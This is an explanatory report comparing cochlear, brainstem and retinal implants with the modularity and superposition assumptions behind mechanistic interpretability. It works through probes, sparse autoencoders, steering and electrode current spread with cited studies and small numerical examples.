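# What neural prosthetics and brain-computer interfaces reveal about modularity assumptions in interpretability

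## What do neural implants do, and what does interpretability assume?

A neural implant is an electronic device that sits in or near nervous tissue and exchanges electrical signals with it. Some implants stimulate nerve cells to replace a lost sense. Others record from nerve cells so that a paralysed person can move a cursor or speak through a computer. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does from the numbers inside it. Researchers in both fields work on large networks that nobody designed part by part, and they hope to find parts that carry one thing at a time, so that someone can read or change one signal and leave the rest alone. That hope is the modularity assumption. Researchers have tested a version of it in patients with implants for decades. Few papers compare those results with results from AI models, and most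 of the links between the two are analogies.

### Devices that write and devices that read

Nerve cells, or neurons, signal with action potentials, which are all-or-nothing electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. Because the pulses look much alike, the information lies in which neurons fire and when. The simplest summary is the firing rate, the number of pulses a neuron produces per second. For example, a neuron in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that drives movement, might fire 10 times a second at rest and 40 times a second when a person tries to move a hand to the left. Its firing rate then carries some information about the intended movement. The firing rates of a hundred such neurons are the nearest biological counterpart of an activation, the list of numbers that a layer of an AI model produces for a given input.

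An electrode is a small conducting contact. A recording electrode picks up the voltage changes that nearby neurons cause when they fire, often from several cells at once. A stimulating electrode passes current into the tissue and triggers pulses in any excitable cells within reach. An electrode together with the signal it carries is a channel. If the currents from two electrodes reach the same cells, the electrodes provide fewer than two independent channels.

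Rana, Babushkina and colleagues (2025), in *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, call the two directions "read" and "write", and note that most current devices do only one. Cochlear and retinal implants both write. A cochlear implant's external microphone picks up sound, and the implanted part turns it into electrical pulses for the hearing nerve. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in neuroprostheses*, describe two retinal implants, Argus II and PRIMA. Argus II has 60 electrodes on the inner surface of the retina, where the current mainly reaches ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. PRIMA has 378 light-sensitive pixels underneath the retina and stimulates bipolar cells, which come one step before ganglion cells in the visual pathway. Wearers of either device see phosphenes, which are flashes or shapes of light.

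A motor interface reads activity from the cortex through electrodes, often in a Utah array, a small grid of needle-like contacts. Rana and colleagues still call the array the gold standard for invasive recording, 25 years after its introduction. A decoder, an algorithm that estimates what the person intends from the recorded activity, then drives a cursor, a robot arm or a speech synthesiser.

Papers differ on what counts as a brain-computer interface. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* excludes cochlear implants because they neither record neural activity nor control an external device. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) uses "implanted brain–computer interfaces" for stimulating devices as well. This report uses the term in the narrower sense, for devices that read neural activity, because that is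 more convenient here. A few newer systems both read and stimulate, for example by decoding arm movements from the motor cortex while stimulating another part of the brain to return a sense of touch.

The direction of the signal matters because recording and stimulating devices fail differently. If a recording electrode picks up a mixture of signals, engineers can retrain the decoder to separate them, since the decoder is software outside the tissue. A stimulator's current makes every cell it reaches fire, and engineers cannot separate the resulting signals before the rest of the nervous system receives them.

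AI researchers likewise read from a model with probes and sparse autoencoders and write to it by steering. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls these measurement and intervention. Unlike with a brain, anyone who has a copy of a model can read every number in it and set any of them exactly, so any remaining failures come from the way the model stores information or from the method, not from imprecise electrodes.

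### From single neurons to features

The modularity assumption in interpretability starts fairly clearly with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which makes three claims about networks that recognise images. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, sub-networks that a person can read as an algorithm. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models. Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and compared them with Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, the last of which was badly wrong.

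Their best evidence came from curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that each respond to a curved edge in one orientation. The group checked them in seven ways. When they rotated a picture, one detector stopped responding as the detector for the next orientation started. When they set all the weights by hand, following their own account of how the detectors work, the result behaved much like the trained version.

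The same essay gave a counterexample, an InceptionV1 neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Elsewhere in the network, one layer had a clean car detector, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. This makes circuits harder to read from the weights, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations.

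Four years later, *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) still gave the three claims as the field's main assumptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is more guarded. It describes the task as finding where to carve a network "at its joints" and concludes that the obvious units are poor choices. Single neurons and attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, are polysemantic, and whole layers are too coarse. That leaves directions in the network's activation space, which can't be read off its wiring and have to be found by some other method. The paper adds that there is no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that the idea behind the most popular method of finding features may turn out to be useful without being true.

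The assumption has weakened since 2020. Most researchers no longer expect a feature to have its own neuron, but they still expect to be able to read and change it by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds both expectations into its working definition: a feature is a geometric structure in the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. Put simply, a feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents, and most work treats it as a direction in activation space. Studies often make further assumptions without stating them. *Position* (2026), an audit of published studies, gives the examples that a feature does not break down into simpler ones and that the information a probe finds is in a few neurons or a small subspace.

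### Reading and writing as arithmetic

A layer with n units produces n numbers, which one can treat as a point x in n-dimensional space. The linear picture says that this point is a sum:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + ε

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one for feature i, aᵢ is the feature's strength, and ε is noise, or whatever the features don't explain. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, illustrate the idea with an image model. They added the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both.

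*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in some language models. The weak version survives, partly because it is hard to refute.

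**Reading with a probe.** A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read one chosen variable from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·x by multiplying each activation in x by a matching weight in w and adding up the products. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. The choice of variable can greatly affect the probe's accuracy. Lee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. With the same model and board, probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent.

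Steering writes to a model by replacing an activation x with x + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. In the best-known case, researchers turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model mentioned the bridge more often.

**Reading without labels.** A probe finds only what its maker thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for all the directions at once, and it has two halves:

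encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z

ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero. The list z is several times longer than x, and each column of W_dec is a candidate for one of the directions dᵢ. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Barez and colleagues explain that the columns of W_dec usually have to keep length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making z any sparser. Training produces a dictionary of unlabelled directions. A person or another model then has to label each direction by looking at what activates it, and researchers disagree about how well the directions match the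 model's own working parts.

### Three features in two dimensions

An SAE needs a dictionary longer than x because of superposition: a network can store more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to the geometry behind it. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The price is interference, the error in reading or writing one feature that comes from its overlap with others. If one reads feature i with its own direction, the result is

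dᵢ·x = aᵢ + (the sum over all other features j of aⱼ × dᵢ·dⱼ) + dᵢ·ε

and the middle term is the interference.

In a large model each overlap dᵢ·dⱼ can be tiny. In two dimensions it is big enough to follow by hand. Take three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair overlaps by −0.5. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the grid of all such overlaps the interference matrix; here it has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Leave out the noise, let each active feature have strength 1, and the readouts are these:

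| Active features | x | Readouts for 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reading is perfect. When two are active, each is read at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as when no feature is active.

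Choosing a different w does not help. To read feature 1 cleanly, w would have to give 1 on d₁ and 0 on both d₂ and d₃, and therefore 1 on the sum of all three. But that sum is zero, and any w gives 0 on zero. A single readout is also ambiguous, since 0.5 for feature 1 could mean feature 1 alone at half strength or features 1 and 2 both at full strength. A decoder can tell these cases apart if it uses all three readouts and at most two features are ever active, but this requires more than one weighted sum.

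The arrangement works because each feature is usually inactive. If each of three features is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then at least one is active on about 3 per cent of inputs, and two or more collide in only about 1 per cent of those cases. If each is active on 50 per cent of inputs, collisions occur in 57 per cent of the cases where at least one is active. The same reasoning applies to large models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the interference sum may have thousands of terms, but most of them are zero at any moment.

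Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call the implications for real networks very unclear. Barez and colleagues still list superposition in language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways.

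The same overlaps also affect writing. Suppose feature 2 is active at strength 1 and we steer towards feature 1 by adding 2d₁. The readout for feature 2 drops from 1 to 0, even though we didn't target it. If feature 2 had been inactive, its readout would have dropped from 0 to −1, and ReLU would have hidden the change. A steering test on inputs with few active features can therefore miss damage that appears when many are active.

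The sparsity penalty also creates a problem in the triangle example. When features 1 and 2 are both active, x has length 1. An SAE can reconstruct it from the two separate entries at a penalty of 2λ, or from a single extra entry for the pair at a penalty of λ. If the pair occurs often enough, the lower penalty can lead the SAE to learn the combination as if it were a single feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite this kind of composition as one sign that sparse representations are not always interpretable.

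### Five things that "modular" can mean

The triangle, cochleas and language models are all modular in some ways and not in others. Calling something "modular" can mean at least five different things.

| Property | Claim | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Localised | An identifiable place carries the function or variable | A car keeps its fuel in one tank |
| Separable | One can read or write a variable without reading or writing others | One slider on a mixing desk changes the volume of one instrument |
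| Composable | A variable keeps the same code when others are active | The 3 in 137 means thirty whatever digits stand beside it |
| Repeatable | The same parts turn up on another day, in another individual or in another training run | The accelerator is the right-hand pedal in every car |
| Used | Later processing depends on the variable, so changing it changes behaviour as predicted | Warming a thermostat with a hand switches the heating off |

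A system can have some of these properties without the others. A basin with a hot and a cold tap has no temperature tap, so temperature is not localised. It is still separable, because opening the hot tap a little and closing the cold one by the same amount warms the water without changing the flow. A direction works the same way, as a fixed combination of changes across several units. English spelling is localised but not composable, since the letter p has a definite place in a written word but changes its sound when an h follows. The light switches in a hallway each control one lamp, but the next house has them in another order, so the layout does not carry over. A thermometer on the wall beside the thermostat gives the same temperature, but warming it does not affect the heating, because the heating system does not use that reading.

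The three features at 120 degrees are not localised, because each of the two numbers in x mixes several of them. They are strictly composable, since each feature adds the same direction whatever else is active, but no linear readout can separate them when two are active at once. Whether they are repeatable depends on what one compares. In the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the output depends only on the overlaps between directions, so rotating the whole triangle doesn't change what the network does. Two training runs could therefore learn the same three features but share none of the numbers. Inspecting x alone can't show whether a later layer uses the triangle. To find that out, someone has to change x and watch the output.

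## Why do cochlear implants restore speech with so few channels?

A healthy inner ear sorts sound by frequency before it reaches the brain. The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube with a flexible strip, the basilar membrane, running along it. The strip is narrow and stiff at the entrance, or base, and wide and slack at the far end, or apex, so high notes shake the base most and low notes shake the apex most. Hair cells along the strip turn the shaking into electrical signals, which nerve fibres carry from each stretch towards the brain. This layout, called tonotopy, makes frequency a localised variable. Quimby, Wei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway* that the last fifth of the cochlea, at the apex, is an exception, because low pitches there depend on the timing of nerve pulses rather than on their place.

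Severe deafness usually comes from lost or damaged hair cells. A cochlear implant crudely replaces their function, using 12 to 24 contacts in place of about 3,500 inner hair cells. Even so, in *From Physical Replacement to Biological Symbiosis*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) credit multichannel electrode arrays and better processing with raising sentence recognition in quiet from under 10 per cent to over 80 per cent in people with severe hearing loss.

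### From microphone to nerve

*En route to sound coding strategies for optical cochlear implants* (Khurana, Harczos and colleagues, 2023) describes the processing chain that most current devices share. Band-pass filters, each of which lets through only the frequencies within a set range, split the sound from the microphone into one band per channel. The simulated implant in *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants*, for example, has 16 filters covering 150 to 10,000 Hz.

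The processor discards nearly all of the rapid vibration in each band and keeps the envelope, the slowly changing outline of the band's strength. It can do this by setting the negative half of the wave to zero and then smoothing the rest with a filter that blocks fast changes. The simulated implant blocks changes faster than 50 Hz. A 1,000 Hz vibration that swells and fades four times a second becomes a curve that rises and falls at that same slow rate. Two sounds with the same envelope in every band therefore produce the same output, no matter how different they sound to a healthy ear.

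The processor next compresses the sound's range of levels. Quimby and colleagues put the range between the faintest and loudest usable sounds at more than 100 decibels (dB) in normal hearing and about 20 dB in electrical hearing. Every 20 dB is a tenfold change in pressure or current, so the processor has to fit a 100,000-fold range into a tenfold one. If it compressed the whole range evenly, a sound that grew by 10 dB would raise the current by only 2 dB. The usable range also differs between patients, so the processor scales each channel to lie between the weakest current the patient can hear and the strongest that is still comfortable.

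The compressed envelope sets the size of brief current pulses, typically about a thousand a second on each electrode. High-frequency bands go to electrodes near the base and low-frequency bands to electrodes nearer the apex, in line with the tonotopic map. The electrodes take turns delivering pulses, which is called interleaving, because the fields from simultaneous pulses would add up in the fluid. Older processors sent continuous waveforms to all electrodes at once. *The 100 Most-Cited Manuscripts in Hearing Implants* recounts how Blake Wilson's group compared the two methods in 1991, with participants chosen because they did well on the older one. Interleaving still improved their speech scores by a large margin, and all commercial implants now use it.

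Because the electrodes take turns, there is a limit to how often each one can fire. If a pulse lasts about 100 microseconds, only ten fit into a millisecond, so a device with 22 electrodes can't use all of them a thousand times a second. Many processors therefore use only the strongest bands in each cycle, say 8 out of 22. Khurana and colleagues report that a number of studies found better results with this selection than with stimulating every band.

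### Speech through three bands of noise

In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995) tested how well eight people with normal hearing could understand speech from only a few envelopes. They split recorded speech into one to four bands, extracted the envelopes, and used each envelope to control the loudness of a band of noise covering the same frequencies. The result sounds like a harsh whisper without the melody of the voice. With three bands, divided at 800 and 1,500 Hz, listeners repeated about 90 per cent of the words in simple sentences. They had practised for a total of 8 to 10 hours and received no feedback during the tests.

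Listeners' errors show which speech features depend on the number of bands. Two bands transmitted over 90 per cent of the information about voicing, which separates b from p, and about manner, which separates b from m, and more bands brought no further gain. Transmission of place of articulation, which separates b from d, kept improving as bands were added, because place depends mostly on how energy is spread over frequency. Removing envelope fluctuations above 50 Hz did no measurable harm, but removing those above 16 Hz lowered the scores for consonants and sentences.

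Shannon and colleagues took the result to mean that listeners can understand speech mainly from its timing. Loizou and Dorman, in *The role of temporal and spectral cues in speech recognition*, suggested instead that a few channels may be enough to give reasonable frequency resolution. Just as the eye distinguishes a huge number of colours from the relative responses of three types of cone cell, a listener could estimate where a peak of energy lies from the relative levels of neighbouring bands. The original data give this reading some support, because scores rose markedly as bands were added, even though timing was available with a single band. On either reading, the listener recognises speech from the pattern across bands, so a band doesn't have to correspond to one speech sound.

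Simple sentences in a quiet room are also an easy test. The table lists results from similar simulations with normal-hearing listeners, reported in *Relative Contributions of Spectral and Temporal Cues to Korean Phoneme Recognition*, *Development and validation of a spectro-temporal processing test for cochlear-implant listeners* and *Listening to speech with a guinea pig-to-human brain-to-brain interface*.

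| Task | Channels |
|---|---|
| Simple sentences in quiet | 3–4 needed |
| Vowels in quiet | gains stop at about 12 |
| Vowels in noise | gains stop at 16–24 |
| Complex speech in noise | 30 or more needed |
| Picking out pitches among other tones | 32–64 needed, without overlap |

An implant with 22 electrodes provides fewer than 22 independent channels, so it often covers less than its electrode count suggests, which is the first three rows and perhaps part of the fourth.

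### How far the current spreads

The electrodes lie in salty fluid, which conducts electricity well, so the current meant for one group of nerve fibres also reaches many others. Jürgens, Hohmann and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of electrical field spatial spread and some cognitive factors*, model the strength of the field at a distance d along the cochlea as

V(d) = V₀ × e^(−d/λ)

where V₀ is the strength at the active electrode and λ is the distance over which the field falls to about 37 per cent of that. In part of their work they hold λ at 9 mm. Their simulated array has 22 electrodes about 0.75 mm apart, so the field at the next electrode is e^(−0.75/9), or 92 per cent of the maximum.

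They also measured the spread in 14 implant users by stimulating one electrode and recording the voltage on the others. The field's full width at half maximum, averaged over each user's electrodes, ranged from 5.1 to 9.8 mm. For the exponential above, that width is 2λ × ln 2, so the narrowest field corresponds to a λ of roughly 3.7 mm.

| Distance from the active electrode | Field if λ = 9 mm | Field if λ = 3.7 mm |
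|---|---|---|
| 1 electrode (0.75 mm) | 92% | 82% |
| 5 electrodes (3.75 mm) | 66% | 36% |
| 10 electrodes (7.5 mm) | 43% | 13% |

These numbers describe the electric field, not the share of fibres that fire, which also depends on how easily each fibre responds. They still show why neighbouring electrodes excite largely the same fibres. Interleaving the pulses stops the fields from adding up, but the same fibres still receive one channel's pulse and, a moment later, the next channel's.

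In theory, one could cancel the overlap by surrounding a positive current with negative ones, which engineers call current focusing. Let r be the field at the next electrode, here 0.92. In the exponential model, producing a field of 1 at one contact and 0 at all the others takes (1 + r²)/(1 − r²), or about 12 units of current, at the chosen contact and −r/(1 − r²), or about −6 units, at each of its two neighbours. That is a lot of current for one unit of field, and a real cochlea is much less regular than the model. Goehring, Arenberg and Carlyon (2020), in *Using Spectral Blurring to Assess Effects of Channel Interaction on Speech-in-Noise Perception*, list seven studies that tested current focusing in patients. One found better speech perception across the group, but most found no benefit. They add that the tests may have been biased against focusing, since most listeners had years of practice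 with their normal settings and almost none with the new ones.

Adding "virtual" channels hasn't helped much either. Some processors create these between two electrodes by splitting the current across both. Khurana and colleagues cite a study of 65 European users in which none understood speech better with virtual channels.

Researchers have also counted the useful channels by testing people with different numbers of electrodes switched on. In the older studies that Goehring and colleagues cite, scores stopped rising between 4 and 10 channels, although implants of the time had up to 22 electrodes. More recent results vary. Berg, Noble and colleagues (2019), in *Musical Sound Quality as a Function of the Number of Channels*, describe a test of 11 recipients with pre-curved arrays that scans had shown to be in the correct chamber of the cochlea. These listeners understood more speech in noise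 with 22 electrodes, up to 16 of them active in each cycle, than with 4 to 10 channels. Increasing the number of active electrodes per cycle from 8 to 16 also helped, and the size of that gain was related to the electrodes' distance from the nerve. Goehring and colleagues mention other device types that showed no such gain. The limit of about eight channels that many reviews still quote seems to depend a good deal on how close the electrodes are to the nerve.

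Light may eventually work better than electrical current because it is easier to focus. In optogenetics, a gene makes nerve cells respond to light. When researchers stimulated gerbils' cochleas this way, activity in the midbrain was more narrowly confined than with electrical pulses. The work has so far been limited to animals, and Khurana and colleagues note that only about a third of the light sources in one such implant were strong enough to produce a significant response.

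### Blurring channels on purpose

A plateau fits the idea that overlap limits hearing but does not prove it, so Goehring and colleagues tested this by increasing the overlap. Twelve experienced users listened to sentences against a second talker's reversed speech. The researchers measured the speech reception threshold, the ratio of speech to noise at which a person gets half the sentences right. In one experiment they widened the processor's filters so that each channel also picked up its neighbours' frequencies. In another, with eight of the same people, they drove several adjacent electrodes together for every channel.

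Doubling the width of all 15 filters did no measurable harm. Widening them eightfold raised the threshold by 7.1 dB, so the speech had to be about five times as powerful relative to the noise. The amount of widening people tolerated before their scores fell ranged from twofold to the maximum of eightfold. Scores tended to fall first for those with the sharpest hearing on a separate test with gliding tones. This is what one would expect if implant hearing is already blurred inside the ear, since a little extra blur from wider filters would then make no difference.

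Surprisingly, when the researchers blurred only 5 of the 15 channels, evenly spaced along the array, the scores did not change even at the most extreme setting. Switching those five electrodes off did no harm either. Audiologists have had mixed results when trying to improve hearing by finding and deactivating "bad" electrodes, perhaps partly because a bad channel does little damage, so removing it can't help much.

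Goehring, Archer-Boyd and colleagues followed up with eight users in *The effect of increased channel interaction on speech perception with cochlear implants* (2021), repeating the test in quiet and against several talkers. Blurring all channels sixfold worsened performance by 15 percentage points in quiet and 4 to 5 dB in noise. Blurring five neighbouring channels had no clear effect at the base or in the middle of the array, but at the apex it lowered scores in quiet by 12 points, nearly as much as blurring every channel. The five channels at the apex carry frequencies up to about 1,000 Hz, including the lowest strong resonance of most vowels. Goehring and colleagues suggest that listeners could ignore a blurred channel elsewhere on the array because its neighbours carried much the same information. The sentences also gave listeners context for guessing.

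Listeners can therefore understand speech in quiet despite a good deal of interference, but its effects become apparent with noise and music. A second voice fills the same few channels as the first, and the listener can't easily tell which part of each envelope belongs to which voice. Music depends on fine differences in pitch, which the envelopes mostly lack, and Quimby and colleagues report that raising the pulse rate beyond 300 to 400 a second no longer raises the pitch that users hear. Berg and colleagues had 21 recipients rate clips of music with different numbers of electrodes switched on. Ratings of sound quality improved up to 10 electrodes, although ratings of how pleasant and clear music sounds are weak evidence of whether a person can follow the tune.

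### Further along the pathway

Some deaf people have no working nerve between the cochlea and the brain. Many of them have neurofibromatosis type 2 (NF2), a genetic disease in which tumours grow on both hearing nerves, and either the tumour or its removal can destroy the nerve. Surgeons can then place an auditory brainstem implant, a flat paddle of electrodes, on the cochlear nucleus, the brain's first relay for sound. Wong, Kozin and colleagues (2019), in *Auditory Brainstem Implants*, describe the external parts as identical to those of a cochlear implant. The comparison is useful because the chain from microphone to pulses stays broadly the same, and the main change is where the pulses arrive.

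The results are much worse on average. Most users become aware of sounds around them and lip-read better, but only a minority understand open-set speech, meaning sentences heard without a list of possible answers. Behr, Schwager and Hofmann (2019, *Abstracts DGNC*) found that 26 of 84 NF2 patients from six centres recognised more than 30 per cent of open-set sentences.

The latest results vary just as widely. Bennion, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception*, reviewed 16 patients, all but one with NF2. All 16 became aware of sound, using 12 electrodes on average, and 14 reached at least an early stage of speech understanding. Ten still used the device every day, and the six who had stopped could all hear with the other ear. Two patients who had received a second implant did far better than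 the rest. One, whose first device had broken before anyone switched it on, understood 57 per cent of sentences by ear alone. The other, a 34-year-old man with working implants on both sides, understood 92 per cent.

If poor selectivity were the main problem, electrodes that reach deeper into the nucleus should help. To try to exploit the nucleus's tonotopic layout, engineers built a device with 8 or 10 needles that went 1 to 2 mm into the tissue, alongside 10 or 12 surface electrodes. Wong and colleagues report that in ten NF2 patients it needed less current and stimulated more selectively, but the patients understood speech no better than those with surface electrodes alone. Serious side effects ended the programme. The trial is weaker evidence against the selectivity explanation than it seems, however, because fewer than a quarter of the needles, or about two per patient, produced any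 sensation of sound, compared with 60 per cent of the surface electrodes.

A few patients have received electrodes even further up, in the inferior colliculus of the midbrain. Its neurons lie in layers, each tuned to a band of frequencies, so an array pushed through the layers should in theory reach the full range of frequencies in order. Rogalla, Seibert and colleagues (2023) report in *Differential optogenetic activation of the auditory midbrain in freely moving behaving mice* that the first human trial gave modest results and patients did not perceive complex sounds. Current spread across the layers there too. Rogalla and colleagues instead used light to stimulate mice that had already learned to report a change in pitch, and the mice could distinguish stimulation at two points 0.7 mm apart. This is encouraging for separability, but understanding speech requires much more than distinguishing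 two points.

### Damage, placement or a different code

Tumour damage is the most common explanation for the poor results of brainstem implants. The best evidence comes from people who are deaf for other reasons. Wong and colleagues report that three of four patients whose cochleas had turned to bone recognised open-set sentences, and three of six with head injuries recognised open-set speech. These groups are small, but they did better than tumour patients who had the same kind of device. Shang and colleagues also report that patients without tumours usually do better. Behr and colleagues found no significant effect of tumour size, but this doesn't rule out damage, because every patient in their series had a tumour, and the operation to remove it can injure the brainstem whatever its size.

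In some studies of cochlear implants in NF2 patients, 70 to 85 per cent of selected patients whose hearing nerve had survived understood open-set speech. Their brainstems could evidently pass on a usable signal despite the disease, as long as it arrived through the nerve. However, patients with a surviving nerve may also have had less damage than those without one, so the comparison isn't clean.

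Placement also matters. Surgeons cannot see the cochlear nucleus directly, so they position the paddle by testing which electrodes evoke a response. Wong and colleagues report that its final position varies widely between patients. If the paddle is badly placed, current reaches nerves that control the face or balance, and Shang and colleagues say clinicians have to switch off as many as 30 to 50 per cent of the channels because of such side effects. In Behr and colleagues' series, the number of distinct pitches patients heard made a difference to their scores, but the number of electrodes that produced sound made no significant difference. Patients who scored above 60 per cent heard 9.1 pitches on average, and those who scored between 30 and 60 per cent heard 7.4. Twelve contacts that all evoke the same pitch amount to a single channel. Patients who had been deaf for less than a year also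 did better. Behr and colleagues considered exact positioning and gentle surgery most important, though they compared many factors within a small and already successful group.

A third possibility is that the code itself changes. Nerve fibres in the cochlea fire in fairly uniform ways, so a pulse at the right place imitates the natural signal fairly well. The cochlear nucleus has several types of cell, and each type receives input from the whole frequency range and passes on a different aspect of the sound. A pulse there excites all of them together. Quimby and colleagues argue that an implant can't easily reproduce the more complex timing of these cells, and they expect the midbrain, where circuits cross between frequency layers, to be harder still. A brain region can therefore have an orderly map of one variable while its neurons also carry variables that the map does not show.

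The man who understood 92 per cent of sentences and the patients without tumours show that this last explanation has limits. Their implants delivered ordinary pulses to the cochlear nucleus, so the code there does not make understanding speech impossible. It may still make success depend more on good placement and healthy tissue than it does in the cochlea. The three explanations probably all contribute, and nobody has yet run a trial that varies one while holding the others fixed.

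### A map, a redundant signal and a listener who learns

Scientists knew how the cochlea is laid out by frequency before anyone built a cochlear implant. *Neural Prosthetics* points out that this layout was common knowledge in the 1960s and that the first clinical implant ignored it. That implant sent a copy of the whole sound wave through a single channel. Users could follow rhythm and loudness, which helped them lip-read, but they could not understand speech through the device. They heard the same redundant speech as later patients and had years to get used to it, so redundancy and practice were evidently not enough without stimulation at several places in the cochlea.

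Shannon, Zeng and Wygonski (1996), in *Speech recognition with altered spectral distribution of envelope cues*, moved the boundaries between four noise bands and found that their exact position was not critical, as long as each band of speech was carried by noise at matching frequencies. Implants often don't fully meet this condition, because the processor assigns frequencies to electrodes by a standard formula rather than by where each electrode sits in the cochlea. Quimby and colleagues list this mismatch among the likely limits on how well users perceive speech and music.

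Speech is already redundant, so engineers don't have to add redundancy themselves. In *The Relative Weight of Temporal Envelope Cues in Different Frequency Regions*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2017) divided the envelopes of Mandarin sentences into five frequency regions and played one or two of them to 40 people with normal hearing. Listeners scored between 8 and 16 per cent with one region and between 58 and 88 per cent with two. No single region was indispensable, since people could understand over half of the material without it. The regions also carried some different information, since adding a second one improved scores so much. Similarly, crossword solvers can miss several clues and still fill the grid, because each answer narrows down the others.

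The listener's learning is harder to measure. In a later review cited by *The 100 Most-Cited Manuscripts in Hearing Implants*, Wilson stressed that the brain can gradually make sense of input that sounds unnatural at first. The 34-year-old with two brainstem implants heard squealing when his clinicians switched on the second one. Six months later, after dedicated listening practice, he described voices as more normal. Shannon and colleagues' volunteers needed only hours, but they had healthy ears and the noise they heard arrived at the right places in the cochlea. Learning also has limits, since most brainstem implant users practise and still depend on lip-reading.

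A researcher looking inside an AI model has no map like the cochlea's and must search for each feature's direction after training. The model also usually can't adapt to a strange input as an implant user can over six months, because its weights stay fixed during ordinary steering, although a researcher could train its later layers further. Of the implant's advantages, a language model is most likely to share redundancy, because written text also lets a reader fill in gaps. This is an inference by analogy, but a model might give a sensible answer after a crude edit, just as Goehring and colleagues' listeners followed sentences with a third of their channels blurred. The sensible answer would then be poor evidence that the edit had changed only one thing.

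## Why have retinal implants restored so much less?

The retina has a map at least as orderly as the cochlea's. The lens projects an image onto it, so each patch of retina receives light from one patch of the scene. Argus II, for years the most widely used retinal implant, fell well short of the small screen an engineer might expect from such a map, with one dot of light for each electrode. In *A model of ganglion axon pathways accounts for percepts*, Beyeler, Nanduri and colleagues (2019) put the best acuity with Argus II at 20/1,260, which means a user must be 20 feet away to see detail that a person with normal sight can see from 1,260 feet. They add that most people with retinal implants could not tell which way a pattern of stripes ran, and that those who could recognise letters took more than 40 seconds to do so. The newer PRIMA implant lets many users read, but the vision it provides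 is still about 20 times coarser than normal.

### Many kinds of cell under one electrode

In a healthy eye, photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals, which pass through the bipolar cells to the ganglion cells. The ganglion cells' long fibres, or axons, carry pulses along the optic nerve to the brain. Retinal implants are for people whose photoreceptors have died but who still have many of their bipolar and ganglion cells.

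*Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells* describes each type of ganglion cell as a separate stream of information about one aspect of the scene. Each type covers the whole retina, so the types overlap. More than 20 types contribute to natural vision, according to *Leveraging current steering and the biophysics of spike generation* (Vasireddy, Vilkhu and colleagues, 2026). Four of them make up most of the primate retina's output and nearly all of it in the fovea, the small central area that gives the sharpest vision.

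Those four types are two pairs of ON and OFF cells. An ON cell fires when its patch of the scene gets brighter, and an OFF cell fires when it gets darker. The two therefore do not normally fire at the same moment, as *Selective Activation of Retinal Ganglion Cell Subtypes Through Targeted Electrical Stimulation Parameters* points out. But an Argus II electrode is 200 micrometres (µm) across, wide enough to cover hundreds of photoreceptors in a healthy eye, and Beyeler and colleagues note that its current inevitably excites both kinds of cell. The brain then receives "brighter" and "darker" signals from the same spot at once and has no rule for interpreting the combination.

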